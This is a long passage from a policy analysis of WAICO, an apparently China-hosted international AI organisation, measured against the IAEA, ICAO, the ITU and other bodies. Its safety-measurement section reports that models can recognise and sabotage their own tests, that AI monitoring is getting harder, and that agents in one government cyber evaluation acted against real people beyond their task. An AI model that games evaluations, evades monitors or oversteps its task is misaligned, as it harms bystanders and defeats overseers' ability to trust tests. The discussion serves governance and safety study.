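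The promises of access to AI are newer and much less specific than the promise of a reserved orbital position. At WAICO's launch, China pledged 5,000 training places over five years. It also plans to bring its AI weather warnings to 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, Caixin Global reports. He had called for $3 billion at the New Delhi summit in February. The table compares the Chinese places and the UN fund with the ITU's AI for Good programme.

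| Promise | Amount | Source of money | Rule for sharing it out | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training places | 5,000 over five years | China | None published | No published count of trainees known |
| UN fund for AI | $3 billion sought | Voluntary contributions | Not yet decided | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| ITU's AI for Good | No fixed sum | ITU, partner governments and sponsors | Mostly open events and courses | Attendance, courses and competitions |

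If the Chinese places were shared equally among about 130 developing countries, each country would get seven or eight a year. That could matter to a small ministry with no AI staff, but it is modest by China's own standards. In 2024, China offered African countries alone 60,000 training places of all kinds over three years. The announcement of the AI places also did not specify how long the courses last, and a two-week seminar would do far less for a country than a master's degree.

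China made the pledge, not WAICO, which had no treaty in force and no budget. If China chooses the trainees, Kenya's equal vote in WAICO's Council gives it no say over how many places it gets. Blablová's CEIAS assessment describes WAICO as mostly a "container" for AI activities China already carries out with individual countries. If so, some of the 5,000 places may be on existing courses under a new name. China could settle this by publishing how many people it trained from each country in the years before WAICO.

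Governments also asked for more than training. At the launch, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. A trained official without either can make little use of the training, much as a country without a satellite can make little use of an orbital slot.

The UN fund could pay for computers if it gets the money. Three billion dollars is about $1.50 for each person still offline, and it would fall within Curl's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for sharing AI's benefits only if donors gave that much every year. Guterres said that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI skills, which so far is evidence of interest. If contributions are voluntary, the fund would have approved projects waiting for a donor, as the IAEA does, unless governments committed money several years ahead.

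AI for Good has the longest record of the three, though most of it shows what the programme has done rather than what effect it has had. More than 10,000 people attended its 2025 summit in Geneva, and its courses and competitions are open to people in any country. Even so, it is easier to take part with a good internet connection, fluent English and an employer who will pay for the flight. The ITU could learn more by following up a sample of past projects. If a crop-disease tool won a prize in 2021, for example, the ITU could check whether farmers still use it.

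### UNESCO and the fair treatment of people

All these promises concern what countries receive. UNESCO has made the main worldwide promise about how AI should treat individuals. Its 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation calls on governments to prevent discrimination and give people a remedy when AI harms them, and it says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is voluntary, and UNESCO cannot investigate a complaint from someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm.

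UNESCO helps governments apply the recommendation through a readiness assessment. Local experts answer questions about the country's laws, institutions, data, education and infrastructure, then propose changes. By 2025 UNESCO counted about 70 countries as taking part, including some that had only begun. At most a few dozen had completed and published a report. Unlike ICAO's audits, the assessments produce no ranking, and a government that ignores the proposals faces no consequence.

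Chile was one of the first countries to finish UNESCO's assessment. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate risky uses of AI. This was a real change in conduct, but UNESCO's influence on it is less clear, because Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, before UNESCO's recommendation existed, and the bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act. Governments that volunteer for an assessment are also likely to have already planned to act.

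A readiness assessment can show whether a country has a law against discrimination, but not how often its computer systems discriminate. The Netherlands had strong privacy laws when its tax authority used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents and demanded repayments that ruined some of them.

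Journalists, members of parliament and the families' lawyers exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The parents achieved this because they had courts, a free press and a regulator that could demand the tax authority's files. In a country without these, someone in the same position could cite UNESCO's recommendation but would have nobody to enforce it.

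## Who controls the organisation through votes, money and staff?

Giving every member an equal vote would not by itself make WAICO independent of China. A government can also steer an organisation by funding it, supplying its senior staff, hosting its offices or drafting the texts its members discuss. In the IAEA, ICAO and the ITU, governments have often used these methods to decide who takes part and which work gets funded. They have had less success changing the findings that staff report.

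### Seats and votes

The IAEA's Board of Governors chooses some of its own members. Each year the outgoing Board designates about thirteen countries, mostly because they are advanced in nuclear technology. This allows countries such as the United States and Russia to stay on the Board without ever having to win an election. The General Conference elects the other 22 members from the world's regions for two-year terms. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge the Board to 43, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect.

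A designated country still has only one of the 35 votes, so the United States needs allies, and it sometimes wins them by bargaining over something else. In January 2006 its ambassador to India, David Mulford, warned that an agreement to supply India with nuclear technology would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted with the United States the following month, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The pressure may have changed India's vote, but that vote did not decide the result.

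ICAO's members elect all 36 countries on its Council every three years. According to ICAO's election rules, the first part of the vote is for states of chief importance in air transport, the second for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the third for states from regions that would otherwise go unrepresented. The ballot is secret, and a candidate needs a majority of the states that vote.

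In 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, Russia stood in the first part of the ICAO Council election and got 80 votes when it needed 86, FlightGlobal reported. The other ten candidates each received more than 140. It was the first time members had voted a country off the Council, according to ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*. Russia stood again in 2025 and got 87 votes, but it needed 93 because more states voted, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). The thresholds imply that Russia's share was about 47 percent both times.

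The secret ballot probably helped, because governments that depend on Russia for trade or weapons could vote against it without being identified. But losing the seat had a limited effect on Russia. In May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight 17, in a case that Australia and the Netherlands had brought. Russia rejected the ruling. It could not have voted on the case even with a seat, because the Chicago Convention bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party.

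China has been more successful in keeping Taiwan out of ICAO. Taiwan has had no place there since 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat, although Taiwanese controllers manage some of Asia's busier airspace. In 2013 Taiwanese officials attended the ICAO Assembly as guests, with Beijing's consent. Taiwan then elected a president whom Beijing distrusted, and ICAO did not invite it to the next Assembly, in 2016, even though the United States supported an invitation. In January 2020 the staff running ICAO's Twitter account blocked people who criticised Taiwan's exclusion.

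China's influence changed who attended and what the staff would tolerate in public. There is little sign that it changed the safety standards. Taiwan follows those standards, but its regulator has no part in writing them and gets some technical information late and second-hand. This is unfair to Taiwan and makes things slightly worse for everyone who flies through its airspace.

### Money

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. It used that leverage openly in September 1982, when the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor the year before. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld money. It returned in 1983 after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

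Assessed contributions did not prevent this, because the IAEA cannot force a government to pay. A member loses its vote only when it has fallen two years behind. But the assessment scale fixes what each country owes, so a government that wants to punish the agency by withholding money has to break a rule in public, whereas a voluntary donor can give less the next year without explanation.

The American share of the budget did not change what the agency reported about Iraq in 2003. The US government badly wanted evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, but the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was none.

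Voluntary contributions have had more effect on what work the agency does. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and other rich countries wanted nuclear material better protected against terrorists. In 2002 the agency set up a voluntary fund, which has paid for most of its nuclear security work since. Developing countries have complained that this work attracted donors more easily than the technical cooperation they wanted. The work is useful, but the donors chose it, and the membership as a whole might not have paid for so much of it.

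### The head and the staff

In early 2020, Chinese nationals led four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, including ICAO and the ITU. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies*, an article on the political science site Good Authority, describes how China had won the leadership of the Food and Agriculture Organization the year before. China forgave debts owed by Cameroon a month before Cameroon withdrew its candidate. American officials also accused China of threatening exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. The timing of the debt relief suggests a deal but doesn't prove one. A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy because the buyer can't check them, but a buyer can see whether a country has withdrawn its candidate.

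China's gains did not last. Its candidate to lead a fifth agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization, lost in March 2020 to a Singaporean whom the United States supported. By 2023 China led only the Food and Agriculture Organization. Tang reported in *China-West tensions raise questions about limits of Beijing’s influence* that China was still under-represented in senior posts compared with the main Western economies.

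In the ITU's 2022 election for Secretary-General, the American official Doreen Bogdan-Martin beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had once worked for Huawei, by 139 votes to 25. Russia wanted governments to have more control over the internet, partly through the ITU. In November 2026, Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

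*ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that the United States has largely prevailed in the dispute over whether the UN should govern the internet. Alexander was the senior US civil servant who managed the handover of oversight of internet addresses, so this is a participant's judgement. The 2026 elections left Russia off both the ITU Council and the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies. The United States and China won seats on both, so China has not been shut out under an American head. None of the ITU's five top officials is African, although Africa has some of the largest gaps in access that the ITU is supposed to close.

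How much a government gains from a friendly head is less clear. In 2005 the United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term at the IAEA, found little support and gave up. Four years later its preferred successor, Yukiya Amano of Japan, won with 23 votes to 11, the minimum under the Board's two-thirds rule. American diplomats wrote in a cable, later leaked, that Amano was "solidly in the U.S. court" on the main strategic decisions. Yet after the Trump administration left the Iran deal in 2018, Amano kept reporting that Iran was complying with the deal's main limits, which weakened the American case.

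Rules on staff loyalty may have helped. The founding convention of WIPO, the intellectual property agency, provides that staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government", and the IAEA Statute has a similar rule. But these rules are hard to enforce on people whose governments pay them. The IAEA uses experts whom member states lend free of charge, many of them American, and an expert who hopes to return to a government job has a reason to avoid offending that government. The rules also cannot protect staff from arrest in their own countries. In 2018 Chinese authorities detained Meng Hongwei, then president of the police organisation Interpol, during a visit to China, and a court later jailed him for bribery.

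The clearest case of a powerful member removing an unwelcome head came in 2002, when the United States campaigned against José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier. The United States alleged mismanagement, but Bustani believed he was targeted for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have meant inspections there. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of those present voted to remove him. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back.

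### The host country

A host country can refuse visas, tap telephones and put pressure on local employees. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva so that he could speak.

Hosting alone gives a government little control over policy. Austrians voted in 1978 against starting up their only nuclear power plant, and Austria then banned nuclear power, but the IAEA has continued to promote it from Vienna. Canada hosts ICAO and Switzerland hosts the ITU, but neither country dominates aviation or telecommunications. WAICO in Shanghai is more like the UN in New York, because the host country is also the most powerful member.

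### Who writes the drafts

Companies have more influence in the ITU than in most intergovernmental organisations. Alexander counts roughly 900 companies, technical groups and universities among the ITU's sector members. In the study groups that write technical recommendations, a company can submit a draft, argue for it and have its own engineer edit the text. This costs the company around 32,000 Swiss francs a year, which is little for Huawei but a lot for a consumer group in Nairobi.

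Governments have the final authority, but most technical drafts can be approved without their using it. Once a study group is satisfied with such a draft, the ITU circulates it for four weeks, and it becomes a recommendation if nobody makes a substantive objection. Drafts with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure in which a single government at the final meeting can block approval. A company therefore benefits if others accept its draft as purely technical.

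In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond engineering by suggesting how police and employers might use the systems. Few privacy specialists or African governments took part in the meetings. African and Asian governments often base their own rules on ITU recommendations, so the drafts could have influenced those rules. But Chinese companies were already selling surveillance systems in Africa, and it is hard to show that an ITU text led any government to buy one.

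Another Chinese proposal from the same year failed. Huawei, with Chinese state-owned operators and a ministry, asked the ITU to start work on "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules for moving data across the internet. European governments, the United States and the engineers who maintain the existing rules objected that it would duplicate their work and might make central control easier. The study groups never adopted it, even though a Chinese national, Houlin Zhao, then headed the ITU. The presence of rivals in the meeting mattered more than the nationality of the head. The surveillance drafts met less resistance because fewer people with a reason to object attended.

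Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expects something similar from WAICO. In the assessment published by CEIAS, he argues that training officials, coordinating research and setting standards gradually shape what governments accept as good practice, and that members may then promote those practices in other organisations. Veronika Blablová suggests in the same collection that Chinese norms might spread through models and infrastructure rather than documents. If so, a government's ministries could adopt Chinese methods along with the software even if that government won every vote in WAICO's Council.

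### The same protections in AI organisations

China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement. The agreement calls the organisation independent, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the equal votes support that description. In July Xinhua reported an assurance that membership would not affect countries' cooperation with others or unnecessarily constrain their AI development. This should comfort both governments that fear Chinese control and developers that fear safety rules.

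China's assessed share of the budget could be modest even if the organisation depended on China for most of its money. If China owed 50 units under the postal union's scale and the other 37 members owed an average of 5 each, China would pay 50 of 235 units, or 21 percent, slightly less than the American share at the IAEA. If dues totalled $10 million and China gave another $40 million for training and computers, it would provide 84 percent of the money. The Council could limit this dependence by capping what any one government or company may give, or by paying the head, the auditors and any safety staff only from dues.

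No member of WAICO can match China's money or expertise, whereas the United States and China can match each other in the ITU. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa could organise other members to block a proposal, but they could not easily replace Chinese funding or write rival technical drafts. Admitting outside observers, such as the EU or an independent university, would help them write the drafts.

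Organisations led by the United States or Europe need the same protections, and in some ways their rules are less equal. Forethought notes that the United States alone can veto changes to the International Monetary Fund's treaty, because they need 85 percent of the votes. In ITER, a joint project to develop fusion energy, the EU has about 45 percent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 percent. When the United States helped found the satellite operator Intelsat, important decisions at first required its votes plus another 12.5 percent. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could reach without any European support.

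Formal equality has not protected the OECD from American pressure either. Its members decide by consensus, but in January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the countries negotiating there exempted American multinationals from the main parts of a global minimum tax. In AI, the United States removed "safety" from the name of its institute in June 2025, and the international network of such institutes did the same six months later. The network's work may not have changed, and other members had their own reasons to agree. But it is fair to doubt that a network relying on American cooperation would publicly condemn an American company for releasing a dangerous model.

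### What would show independence in WAICO's first years

According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August 2026, and no choice of a first head was public by early December. If the Council elects a head while WAICO has only three member states, China and Russia could decide the result together. It would be better to wait until at least twenty states have ratified and then hold a secret ballot with several candidates. A head from Kenya or Brazil would be only weak evidence of independence if Chinese officials held the posts that control money and hiring. A Chinese head chosen in a real contest for a single fixed term might be more independent than one from another country who needed China's support for reappointment.

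The headquarters agreement with China will also help show who controls the organisation. It should oblige China to admit staff, delegates and experts regardless of their nationality or opinions, and protect the organisation's files and communications from searches. Staff in Shanghai will need uncensored internet access to study foreign research and test foreign models. Employees who are Chinese citizens need particular protection because they remain subject to Chinese law outside work.

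Published accounts would let outsiders see how much of the money comes from China and from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, and what each donor asked for in return. An external auditor from another member state would make the accounts more believable. The Council should publish how each member votes on budgets, projects and standards, so that journalists can compare the votes with loans and contracts. It should keep ballots for individual posts secret.

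The strongest evidence about who controls WAICO would come from a finding that China did not want, such as a bad result from the Swahili medical tests suggested earlier. The signs to check would be whether the report stays public, its writers keep their jobs and China's next contribution arrives in full. An objection from Chinese officials would not be enough to show control, since governments usually complain about bad news. A critical report on an American model would be a weaker test because WAICO would risk much less by publishing it, just as the American institute would risk very little by criticising a Chinese model.

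## Do lessons from nuclear power, aviation and telecommunications apply to AI?

An independent WAICO could publish a bad test result about a Chinese model, but only if its staff knew how to test the model. The IAEA can weigh plutonium, and ICAO can count a government's aviation inspectors. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI model is safe. AI also differs from the older technologies in other ways, and some lessons from their organisations apply to it better than others.

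### Four technologies compared

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Telecommunications | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments at first, then licensed companies | A few aircraft makers | Equipment makers and network operators | Private companies; anyone can modify an open-weight model |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Crashes per million flights | Frequencies and interference | Chips, calculations and test scores |
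| Do customers punish unsafe products? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if equipment won't connect | Yes for errors they notice; rarely for harm to others |
| Are the leading builders' countries inside? | IAEA: yes, from the start | ICAO: yes, though the Soviet Union joined only in 1970 | ITU: yes | WAICO: China is, the United States is not |
| How fast it changes | Over decades | Over decades | A new mobile generation about every ten years | Over months |

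When the IAEA opened in 1957, governments owned most of the nuclear industry. American companies could not own enriched uranium until Congress changed the law in 1964. A government that made the agency a promise was therefore largely promising to control itself. By contrast, private companies build the most capable AI, so a government needs a law, or some other way to control them, before it can keep a similar promise. Curl counted around 40 companies in 2024 that could develop the most capable general-purpose models. An inspectorate could monitor that many companies, but not everyone who modifies an open-weight model on a rented computer.

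In nuclear power, aviation and telecommunications, officials measure things closely tied to the harm they want to prevent. The more plutonium is missing, the more bombs someone could make, and more radio interference means more lost calls. In AI, the things that are easy to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training, are less closely tied to harm. A model trained with less computation than another may be more dangerous if its developer trained it to break into computer networks.

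Customers push AI companies to reduce some dangers, especially those that affect the customers themselves. A bank will drop a coding model that keeps breaking its payment software, much as passengers avoid an airline after a crash. But if a gang uses the same model to attack a hospital, the bank has no commercial reason to drop it and may never hear about the attack. Some customers may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

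WAICO resembles the International Commission for Air Navigation, an earlier aviation body, more than it resembles ICAO. Governments set up the commission after the First World War, but the United States, which would have been its most important member, never joined. In 1928 the United States signed a separate convention in Havana with Latin American countries, and the world had two sets of air rules until ICAO replaced both.

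The most important difference may be how fast AI changes. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967 and Boeing still builds newer versions of it, so an inspector who trained in 1990 can still use much of that training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow from eight hours to 64 in a year.

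### How long the older organisations took

The IAEA began work in 1957. In 1971 its Board approved a model agreement for comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, and the agency published the agreement in 1972. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, forty years after the agency began work. ICAO, whose founding convention dates from 1944, took even longer to introduce compulsory audits, which began in 1999.

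Those totals overstate the delay, because few countries had reactors in 1957 and the treaty that made comprehensive safeguards necessary did not open for signature until 1968. The time from a clear warning to the remedy is a fairer measure.

| Warning | Remedy | Time taken | Doublings of AI task length in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | Treaty on notifying other countries, September 1986 | 5 months | 1 |
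| Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappears, March 2014 | ICAO rule on tracking aircraft takes effect, November 2018 | 4 years 8 months | 14 |
| Inspectors discover Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years | 18 |
| United States begins assessing foreign aviation authorities, 1992 | Compulsory ICAO audits, 1999 | 7 years | 21 |

Fourteen doublings would turn a one-hour task into a 16,384-hour task, about eight years of full-time work. The trend can't be relied on to continue that far, but a safety test written for models at the start of such a period would be useless long before the end.

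METR's assessments of November 2026 suggest that AI progress is speeding up. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the American developer Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. At that rate, a six-year negotiation would cover about twelve years of progress at the old pace. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Thefgure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and six years of talks would then cover more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

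In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help explains the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Anthropic may have made the same change later, in which case its progress would stay fast but need not keep accelerating.

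That explanation doesn't fit newer figures from OpenAI on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Something other than the 2024 change must have caused most of this acceleration.

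Outside reviewers already lag behind the AI models they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the day before 29 states signed the WAICO agreement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Even with the company's cooperation, METR published its review sixteen weeks after that date. A month after publication, the WAICO agreement still seemed to lack its third ratification.

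An AI body could save time by keeping technical details out of its treaty. ICAO's Council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. The rule on tracking aircraft went through this quicker procedure and still took more than four years to apply, partly because airlines needed time to prepare. Huang proposes in Völkerrechtsblog a framework treaty with later protocols, which would be slower because governments normally have to ratify each protocol. Duties that describe a procedure, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, also last longer than numerical limits because they still make sense when the tests change.

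### Why AI safety is hard to measure

Inspectors can measure plutonium by weighing it, but a model's safety depends on how it behaves in billions of situations, and testers can try only a few of them.

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if people send the model a million such requests a day, a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 still means that it answers almost a thousand of them. The calculation also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and criminals will look for requests that nobody tested.

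Accident rates are easier to measure in aviation than in AI. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, aircraft designs change slowly, and crashes are hard to miss. By contrast, a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. Only the developer knows how many people asked similar questions, and it may replace the model before anyone has compiled a safety record.

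A product can also behave well only during a test. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes a further problem that carmakers did not have, which is that developers have used models to debug the systems that test those same models. A model with harmful aims could therefore sabotage its own test.

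Watching a model at work is the equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. Developers often have one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another, and block it before it does harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been checking how well this works while testing frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight during use as increasingly important because developers still can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. The IAEA's cameras and seals have improved since its early years, but an AI inspectorate's monitoring tools might become less effective while it is still recruiting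 staff.

Developers have proposed limits on pretraining loss, which is easier to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits, including one on loss, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a network. A loss limit could slow the growth of capability and give safety researchers more time, but it would not show that any model was safe.

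### What current tests can establish

Tests are much better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network clearly has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. National institutes can already test for many dangerous abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists two years of government testing on cyberattacks, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people.

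Trends are also more reliable than exact levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's task lengths, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The lengths themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An international body could use such data to warn governments that models were improving quickly. A ban on every model that could complete a 100-hour task would be harder to justify, because the true figure might be 43 hours or 230.

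These results come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Some fairness tests are simpler. An inspector can send a loan model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or nationality, and compare the answers. A few thousand pairs would reveal a large bias. These tests need little computing power and no access to secret models, so WAICO could help its members' regulators run them almost immediately.

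### What a capable AI organisation would need

Curl's October 2024 estimates for enforcing standards and sharing benefits belong to a longer list.

| Function | Estimated yearly cost | Comparable spending |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | UN climate panel: $10 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | UK AI institute: about $132 million; US institute: $10 million |
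| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | IAEA regular budget: more than €400 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | No close match |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | International Space Station: $3 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Global health funds: billions of dollars |

METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of the staff needed. Studying one question at one company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 0.6 of one person's working year. An organisation that examined five such questions at each of ten developers twice a year would do 100 reviews a year and need about 60 specialists. At $400,000 each, including overheads,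 they would cost $24 million a year.

Computing would cost at least as much. Curl notes that the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, produces leading research while spending $30 million a year on computing. That brings the total to $54 million, near the bottom of Curl's range for enforcing standards. The true cost would probably be much higher, because this total excludes lawyers, translators and data centre inspections. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that, by July 2026, rising computing costs were already squeezing the people who test frontier models.

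The organisation would also need a secure place to run its tests. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Britain's cybersecurity agency helped, and few WAICO members could provide comparable support.

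Funding doesn't secure access to unreleased models. Several frontier developers let outside evaluators examine models before release, but they do so voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026), a company that carries out such tests. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on computing and interviews with staff, but had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern, but governments asked to stop a model's release would want to see the evidence.

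An inspectorate that tested only public models would get a partial picture. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump, and that the internal models rule out that reading. Nostalgebraist sees the change in the public data too. Even if the trend is visible there, public data can't show what the newest internal model can do.

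Only governments can give an international AI organisation the right to enter laboratories, and Curl considers this a bigger obstacle than funding. Without that right, an organisation with $500 million could still be refused entry to a laboratory in California. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States control much of the supply chain for AI chips, and Curl asks why they would give an international agency power over something they can regulate with a few allies. A frightening incident might persuade them to do so.

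The way members pay could help or hinder the inspectors. Curl recommends charging each country according to how much it benefits, as the International Maritime Organization does by charging for shipping tonnage. For AI, computing power would be a natural measure, and the United States and China would pay the most. But every member would then have a financial reason to hide chips from the inspectors.

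### Where the older comparisons still help

Much of the record in the earlier sections is about how governments behave, and that has not changed as fast as AI. Donors still prefer to choose what their money pays for, and powerful states still resist inspections of their own industries. These lessons can therefore apply to WAICO even if AI is unlike nuclear technology.

Lessons about inspection carry over less well, because inspectors need something stable to count. These lessons apply best to chips, which are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make, and worst to a model's behaviour, because the next round of training may make a clean report out of date.

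Microsoft recommends comparing the functions of existing organisations instead of looking for the single closest analogy. An AI body might borrow standard-setting from ICAO and scientific assessment from the UN's climate panel. Comparing functions makes it harder to pick an analogy just because it supports a conclusion someone already favours. For example, supporters of inspections cite the IAEA, while those who want a shared laboratory cite CERN, the European particle physics centre.

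An AI organisation that borrows a function from another body still needs to know what made it work. Huang attributes ICAO's high compliance to the rule that governments must report their departures from its standards, and to the pressure of being visible to their peers. But ICAO had to add audits because that rule was not enough, so an AI organisation that copied only the rule would be copying the weaker of the two measures.

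### Banks, climate science and CERN

Banking resembles AI in ways that nuclear power does not. Private firms create the danger, their products change quickly, and trouble at one firm can spread across borders. National regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks all year, which would suit AI better than a visit every few months. After the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974, the central banks of about ten rich countries formed the Basel Committee, without a treaty, to agree on common standards.

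The Basel Committee took until 1988 to agree on how much capital banks should hold, and in 2008 many banks that met its rules turned out to have far too little. Central banks can offer emergency loans, which gives banks a reason to cooperate, but an AI regulator has nothing similar. The committee also did poorly at giving countries an equal voice. Its rules affected China, India and Brazil for decades before they got seats in 2009.

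The UN's climate panel shows that an organisation can inform governments cheaply and without inspecting anyone. It began in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments adopted a climate treaty. The UN's new AI panel follows a similar model. Curl doubts that AI could rely on unpaid experts as the climate panel does, because AI reports would need updating far more often than every five to seven years. Anyone with the right equipment can also sample the air, whereas much of the best evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it.

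CERN is a model for sharing scarce equipment and expertise. Each member state has one vote, and contributions depend largely on national income. When Greece could not afford both its fees and its own research institutes in 2011, CERN temporarily suspended the fees. A similar laboratory for AI would attract technical staff and could give researchers from Kenya or Indonesia experience with advanced models.

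But particle physicists don't have to compete with companies for their equipment. Curl thinks a public laboratory may never match the private sector, where the largest firms planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A laboratory that only studied risks would need much less money, because it could test and adjust existing models instead of training its own. Huang proposes a similar, jointly run WAICO facility for evaluating frontier models. It could start with open-weight models.

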